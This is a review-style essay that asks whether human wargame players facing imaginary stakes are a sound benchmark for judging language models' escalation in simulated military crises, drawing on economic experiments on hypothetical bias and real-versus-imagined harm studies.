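# Hypothetical stakes and human wargame play as a yardstick for crisis behavior

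## What is compared when models are measured against human players

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict and see the results. Armed forces and governments have long used wargames to train officers and to study crises that have not happened. In recent years researchers have also had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games, and several have concluded that the models are too ready to escalate, that is, to raise the intensity or scope of the conflict. The usual standard for that judgment is how people play a similar game. But those people lose nothing if the imagined war goes badly, and nobody knows how closely their play matches what a real leader would do.

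In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave human players and models the same crisis. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The crisis is a fictional confrontation near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Small Chinese militia vessels steer dangerously close to an American carrier group, and Chinese fighters fly over its ships. When a helicopter brings extra guards to a destroyer with a mechanical fault, militia crews fire at it with light weapons. They hit nothing, and the American commander does not shoot back.

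In this game, experts play senior officials, such as the deputy secretary of defense, and work in teams to recommend orders to the president. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid an escalating crisis with China. Each team can choose from seven orders, ranging from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. Some of the orders concern a new defense system that uses AI to choose targets and can fire without a human decision.

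Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) received the same briefing as the human experts, in text form, and chose from the same orders. A single model played a whole team. For the models alone, the researchers added several things to the briefing, including a description of each imagined player's background and a request to write out the team's discussion before stating its choice. They also told the model that it was simulating a wargame conducted by humans and should be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. The experts and the models both chose under hypothetical stakes, meaning that the consequences described in the briefing would not happen.

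### How a crisis wargame runs

The Taiwan game is a trimmed version of a much older procedure. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling developed the "free-form" crisis game in the mid-1950s at RAND, an American research institute that works largely on defense. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) describes it from three decades of practice. "Free-form" means that players may write any move they like and that the staff use their judgment instead of fixed rules to decide outcomes.

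Those staff, the control team, run the game, rule on what each move achieves and introduce new events. Before play they write a scenario that describes the players' situation and how it came about. Jones advises setting it six months to two years ahead, so that the problem is new but the world is still familiar. Usually two teams play in separate rooms. Each represents the top decision makers of one country and has a book of facts about the forces and agencies on both sides. Three or four people are enough for a team, and in teams of more than about twenty, some members hardly contribute.

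The teams debate while the game clock is stopped. Each then writes down its move: instructions to its own forces and diplomats, messages to other governments, and orders that take effect if certain things happen. Normally both teams hand in their moves at the same time. The control team then decides how battles and diplomatic offers turn out, and plays everyone the two teams do not, including allies, subordinate commanders and the intelligence services. It moves the clock forward and writes a new situation for each team, containing only what that government would probably know. A game usually has three or four such turns, and each takes the players three to four hours and the control team another three to four.

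The control team has considerable discretion in its rulings. Jones recommends settling uncertain events by plausibility and the purpose of the study rather than by chance. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, a review of an article on wargames as a research method, warns that control teams often work under time pressure, out of sight and with their own teaching or research goals, and that they sometimes push a game in the direction they want. How far players escalate therefore depends partly on what the control team presents to them.

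After the last turn, the players explain their thinking in a debrief. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) consider the debrief essential because they think much of a game's value lies in how and why people reach a decision. For the same reason, they object to treating games between language models as a substitute. They argue that such games produce data about language models, not about how humans behave in a crisis.

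Experiments need many near-identical games, so researchers simplify them. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of an invented state facing a comparable rival, and varied only whether each side's nuclear command system was open to cyberattack. The Taiwan game simplifies further, with no live opponent and a scripted second move. Whatever the team recommended, the president turns on the AI defense system, a destroyer opens fire on militia vessels, and many of their Chinese crew are killed or wounded. The experts never find out what their own first choice would have led to. Jones had cautioned that a team that knows it has only one move may choose differently from a team that must live with the result through later turns. So a player may face weak consequences even within the fiction.

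### Ladders, thresholds and rates

Measuring escalation requires someone to decide what counts as escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study for the U.S. Air Force, defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, the same act can be escalation in one war and not in another. Germany escalated the First World War when it introduced poison gas. When the Allies later used gas too, neither side appears to have considered it much of a further escalation.

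An escalation ladder ranks such acts by severity. The American strategist Herman Kahn introduced the image in 1965 in *On Escalation* (reissued in 2010). His ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups. It runs from diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations at the bottom to all-out nuclear war at the top, according to Prospect magazine. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) reports that Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to understanding crises and warned against using it as a rigid template for every crisis.

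Later researchers have used Kahn's escalation ladder to measure behavior. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reduced Kahn's rungs to 30 options for a simulated nuclear crisis between language models. Each option has a value, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for a full strategic nuclear exchange. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but not their values. Researchers can use such a ladder to compute an escalation rate, the share of games or decisions that cross a stated threshold.

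How often a model appears to escalate depends heavily on which threshold is used. In Payne's games, the model Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to nuclear alerts or posturing 100 percent of the time, used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of games, threatened strategic strikes in 64 percent, and never launched a full strategic exchange. Because all four figures describe the same play, a writer could make the model look more or less dangerous by choosing which one to cite.

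Accidents also complicate the count. GPT-5.2 reached a full exchange in 14 percent of its games, but never deliberately. Both cases came from a simulation rule that occasionally replaces the chosen action with a more severe one to imitate miscommunication or technical failure.

How often a player crosses a threshold per game also depends on the game's length. If a player has a constant 5 percent chance of crossing it on each turn, they will cross it in about 10 percent of two-turn games and 64 percent of twenty-turn games, though they are equally aggressive in both. Payne's games without a deadline lasted 21.6 turns on average, while the Taiwan game has two moves, so their rates per game are not comparable without some correction.

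Lamparth and colleagues used a score instead of a rate. They counted the aggressive actions in a team's response, subtracted the de-escalatory ones and scaled the result by all actions. The score depends heavily on how they labeled the actions. Both "Conduct Foreign Intelligence" and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" count as aggressive, while on the list for the second move only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. A wary team that gathers intelligence, defends its ships and calls Beijing would score as aggressive on balance. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another, which is reasonable. The score can indicate that a model picked more of the listed aggressive actions than the experts did, but it cannot establish that either of them was too aggressive.

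### Why players may differ from leaders

Even if the count were perfect, the experts' escalation rate in the Taiwan game could differ from a real American government's because the stakes are hypothetical, the people are different, or the game omits parts of the real situation.

Hypothetical stakes are the most obvious difference. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, strongly advocate the method but grant that "Real people do not die in wargames" and that no training tool can produce all the stresses of reality. The resulting error is called hypothetical bias, the difference between what people choose when consequences are only described and what they choose when the same consequences are real. Even careful, sincere players can be wrong about what they would do. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, points out that a game asks people to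 imagine a situation they know they are not in and make a decision in it, although research shows that people are poor at predicting their own decisions.

The players also differ from the people who make decisions in a real crisis. The 214 experts came from universities, the intelligence community, the armed forces and government. Such players probably resemble decision makers more closely than an ordinary survey sample does, which is one of the arguments for wargames that Tecott reviews. But they are not the president, and a career spent studying crises could make them more or less cautious than an elected politician. This difference would remain even if the stakes in the game were real.

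Jones acknowledges several limits of wargames. A handful of people in a room cannot reproduce the incentives inside large government organizations or the time those organizations need to give advice. The format is badly suited to imitating particular leaders. A control team cannot supply all the signals, irrelevant messages and noise that reach a government in a crisis, and the players could not cope with them if it did. The Taiwan game has other limits, including its fixed list of orders and scripted second move.

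A raw comparison between wargame players and leaders mixes all three differences, so it cannot show how much is due to the stakes. If a sitting president played the Taiwan game when there was no crisis, the difference in people would largely disappear, but the other two would remain. Isolating the effect of the stakes would require giving the same players the same briefing and the same list of orders, once with an imaginary carrier group and once with a real one. Nobody can run that experiment, so most of the direct evidence on hypothetical stakes has to come from settings where a researcher can make the consequences real, such as choices about money.

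It is still fair to compare a model with human players. Neither will suffer for a mistake, so a difference between them is a real finding about how they play. The problem arises when the players are treated as stand-ins for leaders. In the Taiwan game, the models were instructed to behave as humans would in a wargame. A model that did so perfectly would reproduce the experts' hypothetical bias and score as no more aggressive than they were, whether or not a president would have acted that way.

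### The player-leader gap

Here, the player-leader gap means the escalation rate of human players minus the rate real leaders would show in the same situation, so it is positive if players escalate more than leaders would. All three differences contribute to the gap, and hypothetical bias is only one part of it.

When the stakes are hypothetical, players may be bolder than real leaders because nobody will die on their orders, so they feel little of the dread that might hold a president back. They may also be more cautious, because a calm seminar room does not produce the fear and exhaustion that could drive a real government to strike preemptively.

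No one has measured how much wargame play differs from real nuclear decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since nuclear-armed states have never exchanged nuclear strikes. Tecott, who is sympathetic to wargames as a research method, writes that it is "still a leap" to conclude that players would think and behave as policymakers do when the stakes in a game represent destroyed cities and millions of deaths.

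The same difference between a model and human players can mean different things, depending on whether the players are more or less aggressive than real leaders would be. Suppose a model opens fire in six games out of ten and human players do so in four. If leaders in that situation would open fire only one time in ten, the model is much further from them than the comparison with players suggests, and the players themselves are too aggressive to serve as a safe standard. If leaders would open fire six times in ten, the model matches them and the players are more restrained than leaders would be.

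## Paid and unpaid choices in economic experiments

Economists can easily offer people the same purchase or bet with real or imaginary money. In the basic design, they randomly assign each person to one or the other. People in the real-money group receive or pay whatever follows from their decisions, while those in the hypothetical group only imagine it. Random assignment should make the groups similar in wealth, temperament and everything else, so any difference in their choices, apart from sampling error, comes from the stakes.

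Hypothetical bias is the average choice with hypothetical stakes minus the average choice with real stakes. If 60 percent of the group with hypothetical stakes agree to buy a mug and 40 percent of the group with real stakes do, the bias is 20 percentage points.

People often choose differently when stakes are hypothetical than when they are real. In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts 36 studies comparing the two in a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth. In 26 of them, hypothetical stakes shifted the typical response on at least one outcome. This standard is generous because a study with several outcomes has several chances to meet it. The count also does not measure the size or direction of the shifts, which both depend on the kind of choice.

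### Willingness to pay

Most of the evidence concerns what people would pay for things. Interest grew after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when lawyers had to put a price on cleaning up the oil and protecting wildlife. A clean coastline has no market price, so economists asked people in surveys what it was worth to them. Critics objected that the respondents would never have to pay.

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, searched more than 500 published and unpublished articles and combined 131 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results. On average, people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent, according to a university news article, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (Crane, 2018). Another meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, also found overstatement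 by a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies.

The factor is less settled than that agreement suggests. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used only studies that asked for the hypothetical and actual amounts in the same way. Across 28 studies with 83 observations, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35. A median of 1.35 and an average of 2 can both be right if a few studies report very large ratios, but they would lead to quite different corrections. Hu also told Crane that the true bias could be larger than the meta-analysis indicates. The "real" spending usually took place in an experiment, such as a classroom set up as a shop, and some participants knew that researchers were watching them.

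Penn and Hu also examined ways to reduce the bias. With "cheap talk", researchers warn people that respondents often overstate what they would pay and ask them not to. This reduced the bias by 41 percent. Stressing that the answers matter reduced it by 95 percent, and asking people how certain they were of their answers, by 99 percent. In one experiment on a consumer good, people who said they were "definitely sure" they would buy it did so about as often as people who faced a real purchase. Auctions, which many researchers had expected to produce more truthful answers, helped little compared with ordinary votes on a proposal.

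Wargame designers could borrow these methods, for instance by asking players how certain they are that they would give the same order in a real crisis. But economists can tell that the certainty question works by comparing people's answers with their actual purchases, and wargame designers seldom have a comparable real decision, such as whether to fire on a foreign ship, to check players' answers against.

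### Risk and the Holt–Laury menu

Attitudes to risk are closer to what a crisis tests. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) reports an experiment that many economists have since copied. It gave people a menu of ten choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery pays either $2.00 or $1.60. The risky one pays either $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both lotteries have a one in ten chance of paying their higher prize. This chance rises by a tenth in each row, so the higher prize is certain in the tenth.

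In the first row, the safe lottery is worth $1.17 more on average, so only someone who loves risk would refuse it. In the fourth row, it is worth $0.16 more. From the fifth row on, the risky lottery has the higher average value, by $0.18 in the fifth row and $1.85 in the last. A person who cared only about average winnings would therefore choose the safe lottery four times and then switch. Someone who switches later gives up money on average to avoid risk, so the number of safe choices, from zero to ten, measures risk aversion.

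Holt and Laury wanted to know what happens when the prizes grow. A formula that economists often use for convenience predicts that nothing will. It gives an amount of money x the value

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

where r is zero for someone indifferent to risk and positive for someone averse to it. (For r = 1 the formula uses a logarithm instead.) If every prize becomes k times larger, every value in the menu is multiplied by the same number, k^(1−r). The ranking of the two lotteries in each row stays the same, so the person should switch in the same row as before.

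In the main sessions, 175 people at three American universities filled in the menu. About half were undergraduates, a third were business students and 17 percent were business school faculty. They began with the small prizes in cash. Some then saw the menu with hypothetical prizes twenty times as large, some saw the same large prizes in cash, and about half did both, with the hypothetical version first. Afterwards everyone repeated the small cash menu. To enter the large cash menu, people had to give up their winnings from the first one, so that those winnings would not affect their choices, and everyone agreed. In two smaller sets of sessions, 19 people faced prizes fifty times as large and 18 faced prizes ninety times as large, with the risky lottery paying $346.50 or $9 at the ninety-fold scale.

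The averages below give the number of safe choices out of ten.

| Size of prizes | Paid in cash | Hypothetical | Hypothetical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | not run | – |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 | −1.7 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 | −1.9 |

In Holt and Laury's experiment, people became much more cautious as prizes grew, but only when the prizes were paid in cash. The share who made at least six safe choices was 40 percent for cash prizes of a couple of dollars and 62 percent for cash prizes twenty times as large. When the larger prizes were hypothetical, the share was still 40 percent. A study that used only hypothetical prizes would have missed the increase in caution.

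Glenn Harrison and colleagues pointed out that the large cash menu in this design always came after the small one, so experience with the task might have caused some of the extra caution. In their own experiment with prizes ten times the original, people made 6.4 safe choices on average if they had filled in the small menu first and 6.0 if they had not. Holt and Laury, in a 2005 reply also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, ran a new experiment in which 168 students saw only one version of the menu each, and found that menu order had not produced the main result. The average rose from 5.7 safe choices for small cash prizes to 6.7 for cash prizes twenty times as large, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when the prizes were hypothetical.

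With small prizes, the reply found an average of 5.6 safe choices without payment and 5.7 with it, so a test of small prizes alone would have made hypothetical stakes seem harmless. The bias appeared only with larger prizes, when unpaid participants made one fewer safe choice on average than paid participants. Reports that payment makes no difference to risk-taking therefore need to state how much money was involved. Fitzgerald cites two findings of no difference from similar menus, by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues in 2021 and Andreas Hackethal and colleagues in 2023.

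Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, notes that some people switch back and forth between the lotteries in the menu, which suggests that they do not understand the task. In Holt and Laury's first small-prize menu, 28 of 212 people returned to the safe lottery after choosing the risky one. Gneezy also describes an experiment in which men and women did not differ on the full menu, but women were clearly more cautious when given only a single row. Confusion can hide real differences, but it would not easily explain why larger prizes changed behavior only when they were paid in cash.

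Other evidence supports the use of hypothetical stakes. Gneezy and colleagues studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices contradict the standard theory of rational choice. People departed further from the theory as the stakes rose, and large hypothetical stakes predicted behavior with large real stakes better than small real stakes did. Researchers who cannot afford large payments may therefore do better to use large hypothetical payments than small real ones. This finding gives some support to wargames, in which the stakes are large but hypothetical. However, raising the hypothetical prizes in Holt and Laury's experiments changed almost nothing, so this approach cannot work for every risky choice.

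### Patience

Paying participants for real seems to matter least when they choose between money now and more money later. Researchers use these choices to estimate a person's discount rate, which is how quickly a reward loses value to them as it is delayed. A person who takes $100 today over $120 next year has a higher discount rate than one who waits.

Jindřich Matoušek and colleagues combined many experiments on discount rates in 2022 and found no statistically significant difference in the average rate between studies with real and hypothetical rewards. In 2023, Brañas-Garza and colleagues assigned people to real or hypothetical rewards in laboratory, field and online experiments and found no significant difference in either the average or the spread of their answers.

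Even here, the type of reward can matter. A review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), describes a 2014 experiment in which smokers discounted money at the same rate whether or not they might receive it, but were less willing to wait for cigarettes when they might actually get them. A craving may be harder to imagine than a sum of money. If so, the agreement between real and hypothetical choices about money is weak evidence about choices made in fear or anger.

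### Giving

The dictator game measures generosity. One person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Giving away imaginary money costs nothing, so most researchers expect people to give more in a hypothetical game.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, tested whether real payment changes how much people give. They asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 online, randomly assigning 380 to real payment, 406 to a one in ten chance of payment and 409 to hypothetical payment. Average giving was nearly identical in all three groups, at around 42 percent of the money.

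The averages don't show that hypothetical answers clustered more tightly around an equal split than paid ones, with fewer people giving away everything. Economists usually expect hypothetical answers to be more scattered, because people with nothing at stake may answer carelessly. In this game, an equal split was perhaps the obvious answer for people who weren't giving up real money.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues then repeated the game with £5 and 308 new participants, who were randomly assigned to be paid, not be paid, or have a one in ten chance of payment. People with real money gave 31.4 percent of it and people with hypothetical money gave 41.1 percent, a bias of almost 10 percentage points toward generosity. A one in ten chance of payment did not remove the bias, as people in that group gave 42.4 percent. As with the lotteries, the bias emerged when the sum became large enough for people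 to care about. However, the comparison between £1 and £5 is not randomized, because the two experiments took place four years apart and the people in the £5 game were older on average.

A third experiment, with 299 people, tested whether participants understood that they would not be paid. When the instructions described the payments as "hypothetical", people put the chance of real money at 30 percent on average, and fewer than 30 percent ruled it out. Instructions to imagine the situation worked even less well. Only a blunt statement that the money was not real convinced most people, with 70 percent of that group expecting no payment. Nearly everyone passed an attention check, so they had probably not skipped the instructions.

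In some studies, the groups making hypothetical choices may therefore have included many people who thought they might be paid, which would make hypothetical and real choices look more alike than they are. Wargame players can hardly make the same mistake, because they know that their decisions won't sink any real ships, though they may worry about their reputation among the other players.

### Effort

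Some experiments measure how hard people work instead of what they prefer. *Real Incentives Really Matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026) compared three conditions: real payment for work, hypothetical payment for work and no mention of payment for work. Its two studies used a decoding task, in which more effort produces more output. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

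People worked slightly harder for hypothetical payment than when the instructions mentioned no reward for output. But hypothetical payment had much less effect than real payment, even when Drobner and colleagues made the imaginary sums extremely large. A higher fixed fee for taking part made people work harder and respond more to the hypothetical rewards, but real payment for output was still a far cheaper way to get the same effort.

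Wargame players also have to make an effort, by reading the briefing, thinking about the opponent and arguing with teammates. If they work less hard when the stakes are imaginary, they may overlook options that a frightened government would search for. But more effort does not always lead to better decisions. Gneezy describes an experiment in Nairobi in which some people could earn more than a month's pay by avoiding common errors of reasoning. They spent 40 percent longer on their answers but made almost as many mistakes. Military officers and officials who volunteer for a wargame may also take it seriously without being paid.

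When the stakes are hypothetical, people tend to offer more money for goods, give more away, take more risk when prizes are large, and work less, while their patience about money stays about the same. Even within one task, the bias can vanish at £1 and reach 10 percentage points at £5. Whether people behave differently without real consequences therefore depends on the type of choice and the size of the stakes.

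### Levels and treatment effects

All these comparisons concern a level, the average outcome in one condition. Researchers often want to know the treatment effect instead, which is how much the outcome changes when they vary one feature of the situation. In a wargame study, the level might be the share of teams that open fire, and the treatment effect might be the change in that share when the scenario includes a deadline.

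Fitzgerald's argument is that a test for bias in levels is not a test for bias in treatment effects. Testing the second requires an experiment that varies two things at once. Researchers randomly decide whether each person gets the treatment, such as a deadline, and whether that person's stakes are real or hypothetical. They can then describe the outcome Y as

Y = a + b₁D + b₂S + b₃(D × S) + error.

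D is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and S is 1 for hypothetical stakes and 0 for real ones. The treatment changes the outcome by b₁ with real stakes and by b₁ + b₃ with hypothetical ones. The bias in the treatment effect is therefore b₃, which Fitzgerald calls interactive hypothetical bias because it measures how the treatment and the stakes interact.

The bias in the level equals b₂ + b₃p, where p is the share of people who got the treatment. It can be zero even when b₃ is large, if b₂ cancels b₃p, and it can be large when b₃ is zero. An experiment that varies only the stakes cannot separate b₂ from b₃, however many people take part.

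Suppose researchers could run a crisis under both real and hypothetical stakes. They set a deadline in half the games in each condition and count how many leaders or players escalate.

| Invented figures | No deadline | Deadline | Average | Effect of deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | 30% | 50% | 40% | +20 points |
| Hypothetical stakes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

In the formula, a is 30, b₁ is 20, b₂ is 10 and b₃ is −20. The bias in the level is 10 + ½ × (−20), or zero, and the average escalation rate is 40 percent in both conditions. Researchers who compared only the averages would conclude that players are excellent substitutes for leaders. If they then used players to study deadlines, they would miss an effect of 20 percentage points and conclude that deadlines do not matter.

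The same mistake would distort judgments of language models. If a model in this invented crisis escalated in 30 percent of games without a deadline and 50 percent with one, it would exactly match the people with real stakes. Compared with the wargame players, though, it would look dangerously sensitive to time pressure.

The reverse can also happen. If hypothetical stakes raised the invented escalation rates to 45 percent without a deadline and 65 percent with one, players would escalate 15 points too often in both conditions, but the deadline would still add 20 points. A wargame could then be useful for learning what makes leaders escalate more often, even though it overstated how often they do.

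Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and some other feature. Few published experiments do this and also share their data.

The first was a dictator game by Ceccato and colleagues, in which people divided five euros between two envelopes. The money started either in their own envelope, so that they had to give, or in the other person's, so that they had to take. Hypothetical stakes raised the average transfer by more than 9 percentage points. The estimated bias in the effect of the starting position was negative and larger in magnitude, but it was very imprecise, so it is weak evidence that the two biases had opposite signs.

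Di Fang and colleagues had people choose whether to buy strawberry yogurt using labels, pictures or a virtual reality supermarket. People were 18 percentage points more likely to buy with hypothetical stakes than with real ones. Hypothetical stakes biased the estimated effect of virtual reality by less than a third as much, and Fitzgerald could not statistically distinguish that bias from zero or from 18 points.

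Benjamin Enke and colleagues studied anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates toward it. Participants first compared the answer to a question with a number made from their birth year and phone number, then gave their own estimate between 0 and 100. Estimates were about 6 points higher with hypothetical stakes than with paid ones, but the corresponding difference in the anchoring effect was 99.7 percent smaller. Fitzgerald acknowledges that part of this contrast comes from the units, because the anchoring effect is measured per point of the anchor. Even over the full range of anchors, from 0 to 100, the difference in the effect would total only about 2 points. The 6-point difference is also less certain because everyone answered the hypothetical question before the paid one.

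None of the three experiments shows beyond reasonable doubt that hypothetical stakes distorted a treatment effect. Fitzgerald's argument relies mainly on the algebra, which would hold even if every past experiment had produced similar numbers for both kinds of bias. The experiments do show how different the estimates can be in practice.

Holt and Laury's reply provides a stronger example, if the size of the prizes counts as the treatment. Larger prizes increased the number of safe choices by 1.0 when the prizes were paid in cash and by 0.1 when they were hypothetical, so the effect was nine tenths smaller with hypothetical stakes. Holt and Laury found that the increase was significant only with cash, which doesn't quite test whether the two increases differ, but their earlier experiment had produced the same pattern.

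Stakes can also change how people judge themselves. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) describes an experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini in which people voted on whether a knowledge test or the roll of a die should decide who received a bonus. When the bonus was hypothetical, people appeared to overrate themselves relative to others, whether the test was easy or hard. When the bonus was real and the test was hard, most voted for the die. Confidence in one's own side also affects decisions in a crisis, though a knowledge test is very different from a naval battle.

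Researchers sometimes compare published studies that paid people with studies that did not, to avoid running experiments with two variables. A 2021 meta-analysis of anchoring found no significant difference between paid and unpaid studies. Fitzgerald objects that nobody assigned the stakes at random. Economists usually pay participants and psychologists often do not, and the two fields also recruit different students and follow different procedures. Any of these differences could hide an effect of the stakes or create a false one.

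The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Fitzgerald discusses a study in which physicians took more risks with hypothetical money than students did. Even if payment doesn't change average risk-taking, it could make physicians more cautious and students bolder, which could shrink or reverse the gap between them. The same applies to comparisons between human experts and a language model. A real crisis might change the experts' behavior but not the model's, or change the two in different directions, so the gap measured in a game may differ from the gap in a real crisis.

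### Should researchers always pay?

Economists disagree about what to do with this evidence. Gneezy thinks the profession has become too rigid about paying participants, which its leading journals have long required for publication. Small payments can weaken the interest people already take in a task, and very large ones can make people perform worse under pressure. Payment also favors researchers with large budgets, and an unpaid study can often recruit more people from a wider range of backgrounds.

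Payment rules can confuse people. Gneezy cites an experiment on a popular method that rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly. When the researchers explained the rewards in detail, more than 40 percent of reports were false, and only 15 percent of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when they received no figures about the rewards.

Gneezy argues that payment probably changes the size of an effect more often than its direction. A hypothetical experiment may therefore be enough to show whether fairness makes people more generous, but not how much they will give. If the same holds for crises, a wargame could show whether a deadline encourages escalation, but the escalation rate would remain uncertain. Gneezy still wants payment to remain standard, with exceptions where researchers can justify them.

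Fitzgerald would allow fewer exceptions, because researchers can safely leave out payment only if they know in advance that hypothetical stakes will not distort the effect they want to measure, and they rarely do. Yet by June 2025, 46 articles had cited one or both of two papers that found no bias in levels of risk-taking and patience, and 15 of them used those results to justify data from purely hypothetical experiments. A statistically insignificant difference does not even establish that the levels are the same, since a small or noisy study can miss a large difference.

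To keep costs down, Fitzgerald recommends paying a random selection of participants, or paying for a random selection of their choices. But in the £5 dictator game, people with a one in ten chance of payment behaved like people with no chance. A larger prize might have held their attention, but the result shows that a small chance of a small payment can leave the bias in place.

On treatment effects, Fitzgerald has the better argument. Gneezy's rule about direction may be right most of the time, but in Holt and Laury's experiments the effect of larger prizes almost disappeared without cash, leaving practically no direction to detect. Wargame designers face a further problem because they cannot reproduce the stakes of a real crisis. They could reward players for winning, but a bonus for sinking ships would introduce a motive that no leader has.

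### What carries over to wargames

The method of these experiments applies to wargames better than their numerical results do. Claims that players behave like leaders on average would need separate evidence from claims that they respond like leaders to deadlines, threats or uncertain intelligence. Experiments with only a few dollars at stake also offer little reassurance, because two of the biases described above appeared only with larger sums.

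The lottery results do not show that wargame players are bolder than leaders. Holt and Laury's menu had an obviously safe option, which a crisis often lacks. In the Taiwan game, holding fire may leave American sailors exposed, and firing may start a war. Real stakes could make a leader more afraid of either outcome, so more caution about risk would not necessarily mean less escalation.

The consequences also differ in kind. These experiments involved sums from a few cents to a few hundred dollars, and the person choosing bore most of the gain or loss, whereas a leader's decision can kill other people. The lotteries had no adversary and used a ten-sided die with known odds, and the recipient in a dictator game cannot retaliate. In a crisis, the odds are unknown and depend partly on an opponent who is trying to guess the leader's next move. Experiments on bargaining over large sums and on harm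 to others come closer to these conditions.

For the same reasons, this literature does not supply a correction factor for wargames. Suppose that 40 percent of players open fire in a game. Halving that figure, because people overstate their spending by a factor of two, would give 20 percent, and dividing it by the median ratio of 1.35 would give about 30 percent. Both calculations assume that ordering an attack is like offering to buy something. Extending Holt and Laury's table beyond its last row would not help either. The bias grew from 1.1 to 1.9 safe choices as the prizes rose from twenty to ninety times their original size, but the largest prize was still only $346.50.

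## Experiments on harm, bargaining and conflict with real consequences

In the experiments that most resemble a crisis, participants decide whether another creature suffers, or they bargain or fight over money that they can all lose. Researchers have compared real with imaginary consequences mainly in the harm experiments. In the bargaining and conflict experiments, they usually pay all participants and vary the sums or the rules.

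### Choices that hurt someone else

Moral psychologists have long relied on the trolley problem, an imaginary case in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built a version that seemed real. Belgian students entered a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, and the researchers told the students this immediately afterwards.

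Of the 192 students who stood in front of the cages, where the shock seemed real, 84 percent pressed the button to spare the five mice. Of another 83 students who only read a description of the scene, 66 percent said they would press it.

The researchers drew both groups from one pool of students, but they filled the group with live mice first and gave the written version to those who remained, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The students at the cages also put the chance that no shock would come at 55 percent, on average. Only 12 were certain of it, most felt very uncomfortable, and the results were about the same without the 12. Still, a setup that fully convinced the students might have produced a larger or smaller difference between the groups.

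All the students had also rated ten written dilemmas. Their ratings predicted what they would do with imaginary mice but not what they did with live ones. Bostyn and colleagues calculate that the results with live mice are 5.6 times as likely if the ratings are unrelated to the real choice as if they are related. The ratings did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how bad they felt about it. If wargame players are similar, their stated views on the use of force may be a better guide to how they would feel about an order than to whether they would give it.

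Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that this was not the first such comparison. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes an earlier one, based on a small game show. The researchers asked whether someone should press a button in a trolley-style choice, and varied whether that person was a player in the show or a member of the audience. When they staged the show, more people thought a player should press than thought an audience member should, but the difference reversed when people only imagined the show. The imagined and staged versions belonged to separate studies, so something other than the stakes may have caused the reversal. Still, it is a reason for caution about Gneezy's rule of thumb that payment changes the size of an effect more often than its direction.

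*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) had participants choose between keeping money and reducing another person's pain. Participants started with £20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, they could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to someone in another room. Spending the full £1 prevented the shock, and spending nothing left it at full strength. At the end, a random draw multiplied the money they had kept by up to ten, so someone who spent nothing could leave with £200. Participants met the other person, who was secretly working for the researchers, and felt a weak sample of the shock. They then watched what they believed was live video of that person's hand reacting, but the researchers had filmed it in advance.

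The 20 people who played this version kept an average of £12.52 of their £20, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Only 7 percent of them said they would keep anything.

In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 percent wrongly predicted that participants would inflict less harm when the shocks were real. People who believe that a president would be more restrained than a wargame player, because real people would die, rely on much the same intuition, though it may be right about presidents.

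The experiment made both the money and the pain real, so it shows only that the combination led people to keep more money. Real pain on its own might have made them kinder.

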